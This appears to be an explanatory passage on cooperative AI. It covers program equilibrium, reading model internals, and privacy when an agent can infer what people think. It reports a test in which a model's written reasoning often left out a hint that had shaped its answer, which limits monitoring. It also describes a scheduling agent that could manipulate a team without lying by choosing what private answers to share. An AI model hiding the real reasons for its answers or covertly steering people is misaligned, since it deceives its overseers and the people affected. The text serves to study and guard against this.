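An agent that works with another program may be able to read that program's code instead of asking it questions. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use a prisoner's dilemma to explain what this makes possible. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. As in the earlier example, both players defect in an ordinary one-off game.

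Now suppose that Ana and Ben each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Both submit this one:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If Ana switches to any other program, Ben's will defect and she will get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It doesn't require either program to infer a belief.

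It is fragile, because a single extra space in one program would make both defect. Oesterheld proposed a sturdier version in 2019. The program cooperates straight away with a probability of 1 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another inside it until one cooperates straight away, on average after about a hundred levels. All the levels above copy that choice, so both programs cooperate. Someone who submitted a program that always defects would get an average of 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 against it, much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

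People can't do this, because they have no code to hand over. Ana could write down "I will cooperate if Ben does", but Ben can't verify that this sentence controls what she does, and she may change her mind after reading what he wrote. He also can't run a copy of her to see what she would do. Public commitments are the nearest human equivalent.

The approach is also hard to apply to the agents companies use now. Companies usually keep their agents' code and instructions private. And a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers, which another program could run but could not read like the two-line program above.

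Researchers can read some of the activity inside such a model. In 2024, Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang showed that a simple classifier could detect from this activity whether a belief was true or false from a story character's point of view. Changing the activity also changed the model's answers about the character, which suggests that the answers depended on it. A model's written reasoning is easier to read but may leave out things that influenced its answer. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer.

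At the end of 2026, such readings are still partial. Some tools translate a model's internal activity into text well enough to help developers monitor it, but not reliably enough to be the main safeguard. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. The scheduling agent may one day be able to check what another company's agent represents about a meeting, but only if that company gives it access. Even then, the scheduling agent would still have to predict what the other agent will do with that information.

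### Should people be readable?

If the agent could read everyone's beliefs and preferences, it would interrupt people less and would know exactly how long Ben's item needs. But Ben could no longer ask for a little more time than he needs, and the five people who dislike the meeting could no longer keep that to themselves. People rely on keeping some of their thoughts private when they negotiate, disagree with a majority, or haven't made up their minds.

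The same knowledge can help someone or be used against them. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return. A model that can infer intentions may work out whether this person wants an adviser, a completed form or an explanation. That ability could also help the model manipulate people, because deceiving them requires anticipating what they will believe. A company could use it to make people want a product, or a campaign to influence how they vote. Street also warns that people may tell a sympathetic system more than is good for them, which could expose them to financial loss or discrimination. The paper describes possible harms and calls for research on how often they occur.

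An agent can manipulate people without lying. Suppose it has privately asked the team about the weekly meeting and worked out who would speak up after whom. If it truthfully tells one of the two boldest members that a colleague objects, it can set off all five objections. If it says nothing, the meeting will probably continue. Either way, the agent has largely decided the outcome, and nobody on the team could tell. A rule that the agent may share or act on private answers only as the team has agreed would help more than a rule requiring honesty, which wouldn't prevent this.

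Asking gives people some control that inference doesn't, because Ana can decline to answer a question but can't stop the agent from drawing conclusions about her walk. However, refusing to answer can also reveal the answer. If the agent asks everyone whether they are looking for another job, those who aren't will readily say no, so a refusal will look like a yes. To protect people who would rather not say, the team has to stop the agent from asking that question and from trying to infer the answer.
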